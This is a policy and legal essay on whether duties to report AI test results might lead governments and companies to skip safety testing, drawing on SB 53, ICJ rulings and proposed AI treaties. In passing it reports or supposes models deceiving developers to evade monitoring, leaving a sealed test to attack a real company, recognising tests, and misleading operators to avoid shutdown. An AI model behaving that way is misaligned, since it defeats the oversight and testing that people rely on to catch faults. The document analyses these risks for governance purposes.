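The American government's own centre tests some models before release, but the government relies heavily on the companies. In September, President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would check on them, according to ABC News. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House had announced that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.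 The auditors may produce more results, but the government will learn of them only if someone is required to report them.

The law in California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, requires them to report some of what goes wrong. SB 53, passed in 2025, makes developers of the most advanced models tell the state's emergency office about any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

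- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
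- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

Most adverse results from safety tests fall outside this list. Tests seldom injure anyone, and a developer doesn't have to report an incident if its model deceives it in a test designed to look for deception. Deceiving the developer during a test of something else, such as programming skill, might count as an incident if the danger was serious enough.

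Goyal and colleagues point out that even the break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger California's reporting duty. The model had left the test and attacked a real company, but nobody was hurt. A federal duty may also be coming, since The Straits Times reported that Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. A duty limited to incidents would probably cover an attack on a real website but not an attempted attack inside a sealed test.

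California's exclusion gives developers no reason to avoid testing for deception, but it also means the state may not hear about the deception they find.

Large AI developers do have to report some results to the state. AI companies use models internally, sometimes before the public can, to write code, produce training data and help build the next model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from this internal use, and to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing and evaluating other models.

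Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that neither set of rules specifies what a developer must disclose about internal use. A company might therefore be able to submit a summary that describes the risk as acceptable but omits its model's scores on deception tests. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose those scores, how they tested their safeguards, and what share of changes to their training process a human expert reviews.

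Charnock and colleagues also consider why companies might resist sharing details of internal use, which could reveal trade secrets or help attackers and misbehaving models get around safeguards. They think companies can deal with most of this by publishing short summaries and giving regulators the sensitive details in confidence. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem of reputation, because a regulator may still be alarmed to learn in confidence that a company's models work for long periods with little human oversight.

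Their answer is that companies benefit from finding such problems before they become serious incidents. Some companies seem to accept this. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safeguards, and used the flaws the testers found to strengthen the safeguards.

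A government that relies on companies' reports also needs to know whether they are accurate. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small AI models to study this problem. A simulated auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different query. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive. In a separate experiment on detecting lies by four large language models, access to one layer of the models' internal calculations was crucial, and deeper access added little. A government that receives only a company's written account has no such access.

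## Does international law excuse a state that did not look?

A government that relies on companies' reports can later say that nobody told it about a fault. This excuse works only if the law holds states responsible solely for dangers they knew about, and not for those they should have discovered. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, has repeatedly held states responsible for dangers they should have discovered. But those cases were about genocide and rivers, and the penalties were light.

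### Three legal standards of knowledge

Suppose a ministry's AI model breaks into a hospital network in a neighbouring country. Under a standard of actual knowledge, the neighbour must show that someone at the ministry knew the model might do this. A test report would be good evidence, but none exists if the ministry ran no test.

The wilful blindness standard applies to people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it. The best-known recent American case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringement* recounts that a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha bought one of SEB's deep fryers and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked an American patent attorney whether it had the right to use the design, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's.

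Pentalpha was liable for leading others to infringe SEB's patent only if it knew it was doing so. Arner (2011), in *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A*, explains that a lower court had required only "deliberate indifference to a known risk" that a patent existed. The U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter test, under which the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness or negligence is not enough, but Pentalpha still lost under this test.

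A ministry might meet both parts if its engineers reported that a model was probably deceiving them and its lawyers then cancelled the test. But a ministry that put the chance of a fault at 30% would probably escape, because 30% is hardly a high probability. A ministry that had never planned a test might also escape, since it could say that it took no action to avoid the result. The ruling interprets American patent law and doesn't bind states, but it shows that a rule against wilful blindness can leave much ignorance unpunished.

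Under a standard of constructive knowledge, the neighbour has to show that a reasonable ministry would have tested the model before connecting it to outside networks, and that the test would have revealed the danger. It doesn't have to prove what anyone at the ministry suspected. Under the same standard, the machine maker in the earlier example had to pay for a flaw it hadn't looked for. Without access to the model, the neighbour may still find it hard to show what a test would have revealed.

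### The mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and crew members were killed. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines, but argued that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel Case*, the International Court of Justice held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself show that it knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof.

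The Court also recognised that a victim may be unable to get direct proof because a state has exclusive control of its territory. According to the ICJ's summary, the victim may therefore rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the judges concluded on this basis that Albania must have known about the minelaying and should have warned the ships.

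The same approach could help a state that accuses a ministry of concealment. Computing logs and invoices, for example, might show that the ministry must have had a test result. The approach would help less against a ministry that didn't test, because the evidence would then correctly show that the ministry didn't know. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, which was one reason to think it had seen the minelayers. It would have had a better excuse if it had posted no lookouts, unless the judges were prepared to say that it should have posted some.

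In *'Handle with Care'*, a book chapter that applies these rules to AI, Coco and Dias (2024) think the judgment does cover a state that should have known. In their reading, a state must not let others use its territory to violate another state's rights if it knows, or should know, that this is happening.

### What Serbia should have known

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2007, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled on Bosnia's suit against Serbia, which had close ties to those forces, and applied two standards of knowledge to the same events. Serbia could be complicit in the genocide only if it knew that genocide was happening or about to happen, and the judges found, by 11 votes to 4, that it was not complicit. But for the separate duty to prevent genocide, the Court held in the *Bosnian genocide case* that Serbia "should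 normally have been aware of the serious danger". The ICJ's press release on the judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), reports that Serbia had violated that duty.

Ignorance was therefore a defence only to the more serious charge. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that no evidence showed Serbian authorities could clearly foresee the massacre, but that the deep hatred between the two groups should have alerted them to the possibility.

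Serbia had also received an unusually direct warning, because the Court had earlier ordered it to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. A ministry with an untested AI model may have had no warning. And Serbia failed mainly by not using its influence over the Bosnian Serbs, rather than by not investigating.

Another limit of duties to prevent harm is that a state breaches some of them only if the harm occurs. Coco and Dias point out that this is true of the duty to prevent genocide and of the Corfu Channel rule. If a ministry deploys an untested model and no harm results, it hasn't breached a duty of this kind.

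### When failing to assess a risk is a breach

Environmental law goes further by requiring states to look for some dangers in advance. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river, the ICJ said that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment before industrial projects that may do significant harm across a border. The ICJ's *Judgment of 16 December 2015*, which decided two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, applied the principle to any planned activity that may do such harm.

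One dispute was about a road that Costa Rica started building in 2010. The road was nearly 160 kilometres long, and 108 kilometres of it ran beside the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. About half of that stretch was within 100 metres of the bank, and parts of it were within five metres. Nicaragua complained that soil from the works was washing into the river.

Costa Rica published several studies of the road's effects between 2012 and 2015, but the Court said they came too late. An assessment has to come before the work starts, so that the state can design the project to reduce the risk. In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (ICJ, 2015), the Court found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the road's impact, even though it did not find that Costa Rica had breached any substantive environmental obligation by building the road. Unlike Serbia,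 Costa Rica was responsible for failing to assess the road's impact, whatever the harm turned out to be.

This is the closest the Court has come to condemning strategic ignorance, although nobody had to prove that Costa Rica wanted to avoid bad news. Costa Rica may have just been in a hurry. A rule that doesn't depend on motive suits AI safety testing well, because outsiders can rarely tell why a state didn't test.

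The judgment also shows how a state can limit its liability by not looking. If an assessment confirms a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the affected neighbour and consult it where this is necessary to decide how to prevent the harm. Nicaragua argued that Costa Rica had breached this duty too. The Court declined to examine the question under general international law, because Costa Rica had never carried out the assessment. It therefore found Costa Rica in breach of one duty, when it might otherwise have ruled on two. The Court awarded no compensation for the missing assessment, because it considered its declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully a sufficient remedy.

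The Court also lets each state decide, through its own laws and procedures, what an assessment contains. The state must still consider the project's size and likely effects, and exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable care. If a similar rule applied to AI, a ministry might claim to have met it by running a test designed to find nothing. A court could reject that claim, but it would need to know enough about testing to say what reasonable care required.

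### Can a state avoid the preliminary look?

A state has to carry out a full assessment only if there is a risk of significant harm. This seems to leave a loophole, since a state that never asks whether there is a risk could say it had no reason to carry out an assessment.

The Court closed most of this loophole in the 2015 judgment. A state must find out whether there is a significant risk before it starts any activity that could harm a neighbour's environment. This earlier duty depends on the kind of activity planned, so it applies even without evidence that the particular project is dangerous.

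Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build the road, and had found no risk of significant harm. It produced no evidence of that assessment, so the judges assessed the risk themselves, as it stood at the end of 2010. They considered the length of the road, its distance from the river, the slopes and forests it crossed, the chance of hurricanes and earthquakes, and the protected wetlands nearby. They concluded that the risk was high enough to require a full assessment, and Costa Rica's lack of findings did not excuse it from that duty.

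In the other dispute, Costa Rica said that Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River might reduce the flow of a Costa Rican river. A Nicaraguan study in 2006 had predicted no significant effect, and experts for both countries later agreed. The judges found no risk of significant cross-border harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to carry out a full assessment. They did not have to decide whether a state breaches the law if it never takes a preliminary look and its project turns out to be safe, so such a state may still escape liability.

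In July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave an advisory opinion on climate change. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) notes that the opinion is not binding but offers authoritative guidance. The ICJ said that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to judge how likely and serious harm would be. Whether a significant risk exists is an objective question, so a state's sincere belief that there is none doesn't settle it. The more likely and serious the possible harm, the more care a state must take.

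Under the opinion, a state that lacks the capacity to get scientific information and act on it may not have breached the duty if it fails to take preventive measures. The Court added that limited means can't justify a general exemption or undue delay. This exception matches the distinction between a state that can't test and one that chooses not to.

The opinion also says that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards risks of which there are "plausible indications". In a resolution that August, the Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, used the same phrase to say when states should assess risks to the environment beyond their borders. This threshold is low, but it could still encourage a state to avoid such indications. For example, a ministry may prefer that its engineers not record a model's odd behaviour in a memo if the memo would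 count as an indication.

However, a ministry can't stop other people from producing indications of risk. After Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, any government using that model could hardly claim to have had no reason to test it. Research on similar models might also be enough to give a government reason to test its own.

The ministry would still have an advantage that Costa Rica lacked. The judges could assess the road from its route and surroundings, but they couldn't learn much about a classified AI model this way. Even if they knew what the model was for, which networks it could reach and how similar models behaved, the best evidence about the model itself would come from the test the ministry had not run.

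### Do these duties apply to AI?

None of these judgments or opinions is about AI, so applying them to a state that avoids an AI test is an inference. Coco and Dias provide the best support for it. They argue that international law covers new technologies unless it says otherwise, and that the duty to prevent significant harm across borders applies to AI as it does to other hazards. In their view, a mere risk can trigger this duty, even one the state doesn't know about, because due diligence requires states to keep up with scientific developments.

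Coco and Dias give the example of a state that lets its companies use facial recognition software on ethnic groups in another country. If the developers had not trained the software to recognise those groups, the state should know that the software may fail. Researchers have documented this kind of failure well enough that the state can't plead ignorance. Coco and Dias recommend repeated testing and impact assessments throughout an AI system's life, with impartial experts involved.

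For military AI, they also rely on Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which doesn't mention borders. It requires states to review whether new weapons and methods of warfare would be lawful in their normal or expected uses. Many lawyers think this duty to look binds even states that haven't joined the protocol. But states choose their own review procedure, few seem to have a permanent one, and the article doesn't require them to publish the results. A review could also conclude that a weapon was lawful without testing whether its software deceives its operators. A model that only summarises intelligence reports might not count as a weapon or a method of warfare.

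The case for extending the environmental rules to AI is weaker when the harm isn't physical. The UN's International Law Commission limited its draft articles on cross-border harm to the physical effects of activities that make physical use of a state's territory. A model that disabled a foreign power station might meet that definition, but one that spread false stories about an election probably wouldn't. Coco and Dias reply that the underlying duty is broader than the draft articles, and that states have treated lost revenue and the cost of relocating people as cross-border harm. Costa Rica has similarly said that the duty in cyberspace covers non-physical harm, including harm from disinformation campaigns. States have not agreed on this, or on whether a general duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace.

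Some dangerous faults would fall outside even the broad version. If a model deceives the ministry's officers and harms only its own soldiers, no harm has crossed a border. Coco and Dias say that a state breaches the general no-harm rule only after it has caused harm and failed to pay compensation. Only a separate duty to assess, like the one in the Costa Rica case, would make it unlawful to skip a test that might have found nothing.

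It may also be hard to say who is responsible for the harm. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the law on responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm is underdeveloped. Marques (2026) writes in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* that states' use of complex machine-learning systems for cyber operations raises new legal problems.

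#### Secrecy and emergencies

A defence ministry would probably say that national security exempted it from any duty to assess its models. The nearest thing to a ruling on this is again the Costa Rica case. Costa Rica said it had built the road in an emergency, during a confrontation with Nicaragua over disputed territory, partly so it could evacuate people. The judges did not accept that the emergency justified skipping the assessment. The road would take years to build, it reached only part of the area, and Costa Rica declared the emergency after work had begun.

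The court said that an exemption in Costa Rica's own law did not affect its duty under international law. By the same reasoning, a government couldn't escape an international duty to assess AI models by passing a law that exempted its armed forces. The court did not decide whether a real emergency would have excused Costa Rica, but a ministry rushing to deploy a model in the middle of a war would have a much better argument for that excuse than Costa Rica had.

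A ministry could also refuse to hand over evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain cited naval secrecy when it refused to produce orders the Court had requested, and the judges drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. If a court treated a secret AI programme the same way, a neighbour would have to prove its case using only leaked evidence.

#### Consent to the Court

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) refers to a special agreement between Britain and Albania. Bosnia could sue Serbia because the Genocide Convention lets the Court decide disputes about the Convention. No comparable treaty covers AI testing. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so the two countries with the most advanced AI companies would be among the hardest to sue.

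The UN General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, without either country's consent. Such an opinion could clarify what states have to find out about their AI systems, but it couldn't force a ministry to run a test.

The invented ministry expected to lose 38 if it tested under a reporting duty and 30 if it didn't. To make it test, the legal penalty for not looking would have to average more than 8. If there were only a one in twenty chance that a court would hear the case and rule against it, the penalty would have to be more than 160, which is higher than the 140 it would lose by reporting a proven fault. Costa Rica received only a declaration that it had broken the law for its missing assessment, five years after it started building.

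## Would a treaty duty to report push states to stop testing AI?

Existing international law does little to make a defence ministry test its AI models, so governments that want such tests would probably need a new treaty. A treaty that only required states to report the results they have could discourage some of the tests whose results it was meant to reveal. The risk is greatest for tests of whether a military model deceives or disobeys its operators, when most of the harm from a fault would fall on people outside the ministry. The texts governments have signed so far are too weak to do much to encourage or discourage testing. These conclusions are inferences from incentives and the wording of the texts.

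### The argument in five premises

A reporting duty gives a state a reason not to test if all of the following are true:

1. The duty covers only results that the state already has.
2. An adverse result costs the state something that suspicion alone does not.
3. The state can avoid the test without anyone noticing.
4. The test is worth less to the state than that extra cost.
5. If the state tested and hid the result, the result might come out anyway.

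The argument holds only if all five conditions are met. A state that had to test couldn't choose ignorance. If rivals reacted to suspicion as strongly as to proof, ignorance wouldn't protect the state. If they could see it avoiding the test, they could infer that it suspected a fault. A state that would suffer badly enough from a fault would want to find it, even if it then had to report it. And a state that could safely hide a bad result would test in secret and fix what it found.

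### Does the duty cover only results a state already has?

Some reporting duties don't depend on testing. If a model breaks into a foreign hospital's network, a duty to report such incidents applies whether or not anyone tested the model, so a state can't avoid it by declining to test. The duty may even lead the state to test more, because testing could prevent the incident.

But some incidents are visible only to people who look for them. If a model has been misleading a ministry's officers for months, that is an incident by any sensible definition, but the ministry will find out only if someone compares what the model told them with what it did. A ministry that doesn't want to report such incidents can stop keeping the records needed for that comparison. A duty to report incidents of this kind therefore works much like a duty to report test results.

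A treaty can also require tests. On paper, this removes the option of not testing, but only for the tests that the treaty names. Negotiators might require a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and not think of testing whether it behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. Even a required test leaves the ministry some choice in how to run it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposed treaties, that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that rewording the prompts can significantly change how a model performs. A ministry that wanted a clean result could choose its prompts with that in mind.

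### Does proof cost more than suspicion?

Military planners often assume the worst about a rival's weapons. If they already believe that a model is dangerous, a report that confirms this may change little. Reporting could even help the reporting state, since allies who use the same model would be grateful for the warning.

However, a treaty can itself give a state more to lose from proof of a risk, because that proof can trigger penalties. Suppose a treaty requires a state to stop developing a model once a test shows an unacceptable risk. A state that has found no such risk can continue, even if its neighbours suspect one.

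A proposal in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) could discourage states from testing. The President of Finland published the statement in September, and leaders from about 20 countries and the head of the European Commission signed it. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That would require evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, and the best evidence would usually be a test by whoever had the model. A state that didn't want the meeting would have a reason not to run that test. The leaders also called for companies to test their models before deployment, which would limit the problem for commercial models, but they didn't ask the same of armed forces.

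A treaty discourages tests it does not require more strongly when it attaches heavier consequences to their findings. A treaty with no consequences would avoid this problem but would do little about dangerous models.

A ministry could soften the reaction by reporting the repair along with the fault. It would then have to convince its rivals that the repair had worked, which is difficult if they can't examine the model. A clean second test might not convince them, because the model may have learned to recognise tests.

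### Can a state avoid the test unnoticed?

Other governments may not know that a secret military model exists, let alone whether anyone has tested it, but the ministry's own staff will. A cancelled test leaves emails and an unused budget. It may also annoy engineers, one of whom might tell outsiders about the cancellation.

Governments that signed the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration on AI safety, committed to "secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). An engineer who watched the lawyers cancel a test might qualify, but one at a ministry where nobody ever proposed the test would have much less to report. The declaration also doesn't require these channels to lead outside the engineer's own government, so other states might never hear of the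 complaint.

Several proposed treaties would let inspectors track the specialised chips used to train large models. Scholefield and colleagues list other ways to find hidden data centres, such as customs records, financial intelligence, energy monitoring and infrared images. These methods can reveal that a state has trained a large model. Its partners can then ask to see the test results, and a ministry that has none would have to explain why.

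A state could still satisfy other states with a weak test, because they can't tell from counting chips how hard anyone tried to make the finished model misbehave. And if the ministry bought or downloaded the model instead of training it, there may be no large training run to find. So it is plausible that a duty to report would push states to test weakly, but less plausible that it would push them to refuse all testing of a large model that other states know about.

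### Don't militaries need systems that work?

States suffer from their own faulty systems, which is the best reason to doubt that a duty to report would push them to stop testing. If a state's drone mistakes friendly tanks for enemy ones, it will kill the state's own soldiers, which is far worse than an awkward report to a treaty body. Officers may also refuse to rely on an untested weapon, and an enemy may find the fault first and exploit it.

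The objection is probably enough for faults like this, because the harm would come soon and fall on people the ministry is responsible for, and the engineers would learn from a test what to fix. A competent ministry would run such a test under any treaty.

Even without a treaty, armed forces haven't always tested weapons well, which is why the Pentagon has an independent test office. The officials who buy a weapon want its programme to survive, and they won't have to depend on the weapon in battle.

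Needing reliable weapons also doesn't make a state run every kind of test. The ministry will want to know whether its drone finds the target in rain, but it can learn that without testing whether the drone's software would mislead its operators to avoid being shut down. A deceptive model might pass every ordinary performance trial, so a ministry could sincerely believe it had tested the system thoroughly.

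The objection is weaker still when someone else bears the harm. Suppose an undetected fault would do 100 units of harm: 50 abroad, 30 to other agencies of the same government and 20 to the ministry itself. A free test would prevent all of it, but the state would have to report the fault, and the resulting sanctions and scandal would do 40 units of harm.

If the ministry considers only its own losses, it won't test, because it would save 20 and lose 40. A prime minister who cares about the whole government would want the test, which would save 50 at home. The objection that states need reliable systems assumes that a single decision-maker counts all of the state's losses, as this prime minister does. In practice, the prime minister may never learn that the ministry was deciding whether to test.

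Neither calculation includes harm abroad. A cyber model might spread from its target into a neutral country's hospitals. Those hospitals may never learn where the attack came from, and if they do, the ministry can deny responsibility. If all 100 units of harm fell abroad, even the prime minister would have no selfish reason to look for the fault, except to avoid retaliation or a claim for compensation.

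Delay has a similar effect. A model may behave well for years and then fail in a crisis. The minister who cancelled the test will probably have left by then, whereas a minister who reports a fault faces the scandal immediately. If the prime minister in the example counts harm ten years away at half its value, the 50 units at home shrink to 25, and the prime minister no longer wants the test either.

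Sometimes the ministry passes the risk to another agency. It might buy a model for its own logistics, where a fault would only be a nuisance, and then share it with the border police, who use it to decide whom to detain. The police may assume that the ministry tested the model, while the ministry doesn't consider detention its responsibility.

### Could the state test secretly instead?

The ministry in the example could also run the test, fix the fault and tell nobody, which would save it 20. Suppose that being caught hiding a result in breach of the treaty would cost it 100. If there is a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost is 10, so secret testing is worthwhile. If the chance is higher than 20%, the ministry does better by not testing.

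Without a treaty, a leaked result would still be embarrassing, but the ministry wouldn't have broken a promise by keeping quiet. If the harm from a leak were only 50, the ministry would test as long as the chance of exposure was below 40%. With these numbers, the treaty stops the test if the chance of exposure is between 20% and 40%. Below that range, the ministry tests and hides the result with or without the treaty, and above it, the ministry doesn't test in either case.

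Better detection of hidden results can backfire by giving states a reason not to test. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that states check on one another for forbidden research through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. The same methods could uncover hidden test results. If a ministry never runs a test, its researchers can honestly tell an interviewer that there is nothing to report, instead of having to lie or expose the ministry.

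An interviewer can also ask why nobody ran the test, and a leaked memo cancelling a test may look as bad as a hidden result. Not testing is therefore safest for a state when nobody has proposed the test in writing. A ministry that understood this would discourage its engineers from proposing tests, which would be even harder to detect than a cancelled test.

### A dangerous capability and a loss of control

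The argument that a duty to report discourages testing is weaker for some tests than for others. If a test shows that a ministry's model can break into well-defended networks, rivals learn from the report that the ministry has a powerful weapon, and the government might want them to know that. The ministry also needs this test because its cyber unit can't plan an operation without knowing what the model can do.

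A reporting duty that covers the details is still unwelcome. Once a report lists the software flaws the model exploited, a rival can repair them, and the weapon loses much of its value. The ministry would be more likely to hide or rename such a test than to skip it. It could call the test an operational trial and argue that the treaty covers only safety evaluations.

This changes if the treaty penalises strong models. A state whose model is close to a capability threshold would prefer a score just below it, and could get one by testing with less time, weaker tools or less skilled staff. If the model scored above the threshold, the state could still dispute what the score meant. Scholefield and colleagues recount Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For instance, a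 model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon.

A ministry gains no prestige by reporting that a model escapes its operators' control. Rivals learn that the model may be unreliable in a crisis, and perhaps also how to provoke it. Allies may refuse to connect it to their networks. But the ministry badly needs to know about this fault if the model could turn on the ministry's own forces. Because the test is valuable and reporting the result is damaging, the decision to test depends more on whom the fault would harm. A ministry would probably test for loss of control in a model that guards its own ammunition, but it would have less reason to test one that it releases into foreign networks and does not expect to return.

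A rival may enjoy a government's embarrassment when it reports a fault in its AI, but it wouldn't want a malfunctioning model to start a war by accident. Two nuclear powers might each prefer that the other find and fix such a fault. That gives them some reason to react mildly to an honest report, though the reporting government can hardly count on it.

Tests can also show that users can remove a model's safeguards. This is serious for a company's public model, because criminals can use the method until the company fixes the weakness. It matters less for a military model on a closed network, where the users are meant to have access to its dangerous abilities.

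#### Whose model is it?

A state has most to lose from bad news about its own models, because nobody else can take the blame.

When a domestic company makes the model, the state can blame the company, and the company's customers and competitors may demand tests anyway. But the government still has a reason to be lenient with a company it favours, particularly if a treaty would make it halt a profitable product. It can stay ignorant by leaving the tests to the company.

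A reporting duty would do little to discourage a state from looking for problems in a rival's model. The finding about the Chinese model Kimi K3 became public even though the American centre had orders to stop publishing reviews. States would still learn most about the foreign models that developers had chosen to publish, because outsiders can test those thoroughly but have no access to models that run only on a rival army's computers.

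However, a government might prefer not to publish evidence that a rival's model is stronger than its own, although its generals could use that evidence to ask for a bigger budget.

### What the texts require

So far, the argument has assumed a treaty that requires states to report test results but not to run tests. None of the four most relevant texts quite fits this description. Governments and companies have signed the Paris Call, and governments have signed an AI convention from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries. The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The other two texts are proposals by researchers: the conditional AI safety treaty of Scholefield and colleagues, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

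| Text | Duty to report results | Duty to test | After an adverse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | A promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings | A promise of outside evaluation, with qualifications | No set consequence |
| Council of Europe convention | No, but states exchange information "as appropriate" | "Where appropriate", and not for national defence | Each state considers whether to restrict or ban certain uses |
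| Conditional AI safety treaty (proposal) | No explicit duty between states | Yes, for models above a size threshold | The state must pause development if the risk is unacceptable |
| Superintelligence agreement (draft) | None in its main text | None in its main text | No consequence tied to tests |

#### What states would have to report

The Paris Call comes closest to a reporting duty. Its signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They also plan a public repository, which could include the results of stress tests. But the declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive", so each government can decide what to withhold. The results a ministry would most fear reporting, such as a military model ignoring its operators, are also among the most sensitive and so the easiest to leave out. The promise therefore gives the ministry little reason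 to avoid the test.

Developers also committed in the Paris Call to disclose their models' "capabilities, limitations, and known risks". In a strict treaty, the word "known" would reward ignorance, because a company that hadn't looked for a risk would have nothing to disclose. It probably has little effect in the Paris Call, because the declaration sets no penalty for breaking the promise. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

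The wording on incidents is even weaker and doesn't oblige anyone to report anything. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious cyber incidents, failures of AI control and early signs of serious harm, and of exploring whether a mechanism for this would help.

The "Reporting obligation" article of the Council of Europe convention requires each state to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, with "details of the activities undertaken" to apply the convention. A state could describe its testing rules without revealing any test results. This arguably rewards testing slightly, because a government that has made its agencies test their AI systems has more to report than one that avoided testing, even if the results were terrible.

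Under another article, states "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. In principle, this could cover an adverse test result, but "as appropriate" lets the state that has the result decide whether to share it.

#### What states would have to test

The convention also directs states to adopt measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before first use and after significant changes. This kind of testing duty covers systems that public authorities use as well as those of private companies. A ministry of health that bought an AI system to decide who receives benefits would have trouble arguing that no test was appropriate.

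The convention states that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope". States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The hypothetical defence ministry that cancelled its test would therefore not have breached the convention. The convention also wouldn't have discouraged the ministry from testing, since it would not have had to report the result.

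In the Paris Call, developers commit to supporting evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. All signatories also promise to follow safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with credible outside evaluation. A government can meet that promise by setting an undemanding standard.

Canada and the Netherlands published slightly different versions of the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds verification, as does the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Neither version explains how to verify that a government had tested a model.

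The Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Call names nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including the American firms Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most, are not on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that they had not signed the September statement either.

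Scholefield and colleagues propose a much stronger duty. Their treaty would "require model audits" for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. National AI safety institutes or other public bodies would run some of the tests, with access to the model's inner workings, and would repeat them at intervals during development. The treaty would "ideally" apply to military models too. Its reporting duty would fall on cloud providers, which would have to tell the authorities how much computation each customer uses.

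The treaty doesn't require states to show each other their test results. But Scholefield and colleagues think institutes would probably need to recognise one another's results under an international agreement, because some may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own country. Institutes probably couldn't recognise each other's results without sharing at least a summary of them.

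There is also a conflict of interest if only the American institute can fully test an American military model, because the institute works for the government that would have to stop the project. It can't refuse to test the model, but it can make the tests less rigorous. A state could also avoid testing by keeping each model below the threshold or using an existing model that falls outside the rules.

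#### What would follow a bad result

Under the conditional treaty, if the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". This is the heaviest consequence that any text in the comparison attaches to a test. It would give a state a strong reason not to test, but the treaty requires testing, so the state instead has a strong reason to influence how its institute tests and what the institute counts as unacceptable.

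The proposal says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it calls for a pause only if they determine that the model does pose one. A poorly tested model could meet neither condition, and the proposal does not specify whether its development may then continue. If it may, a state gains by keeping its institute uncertain. If development must stop, uncertainty is as bad for the state as an unfavorable result, and the state needs a convincing test to go ahead.

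The convention is much milder. States must seek to ensure that the harmful effects of AI systems are adequately addressed and documented. They must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state makes this judgment itself, so it keeps control over what happens after a bad test result. In the Paris Call, developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, but the declaration doesn't specify which test results should lead to a shutdown.

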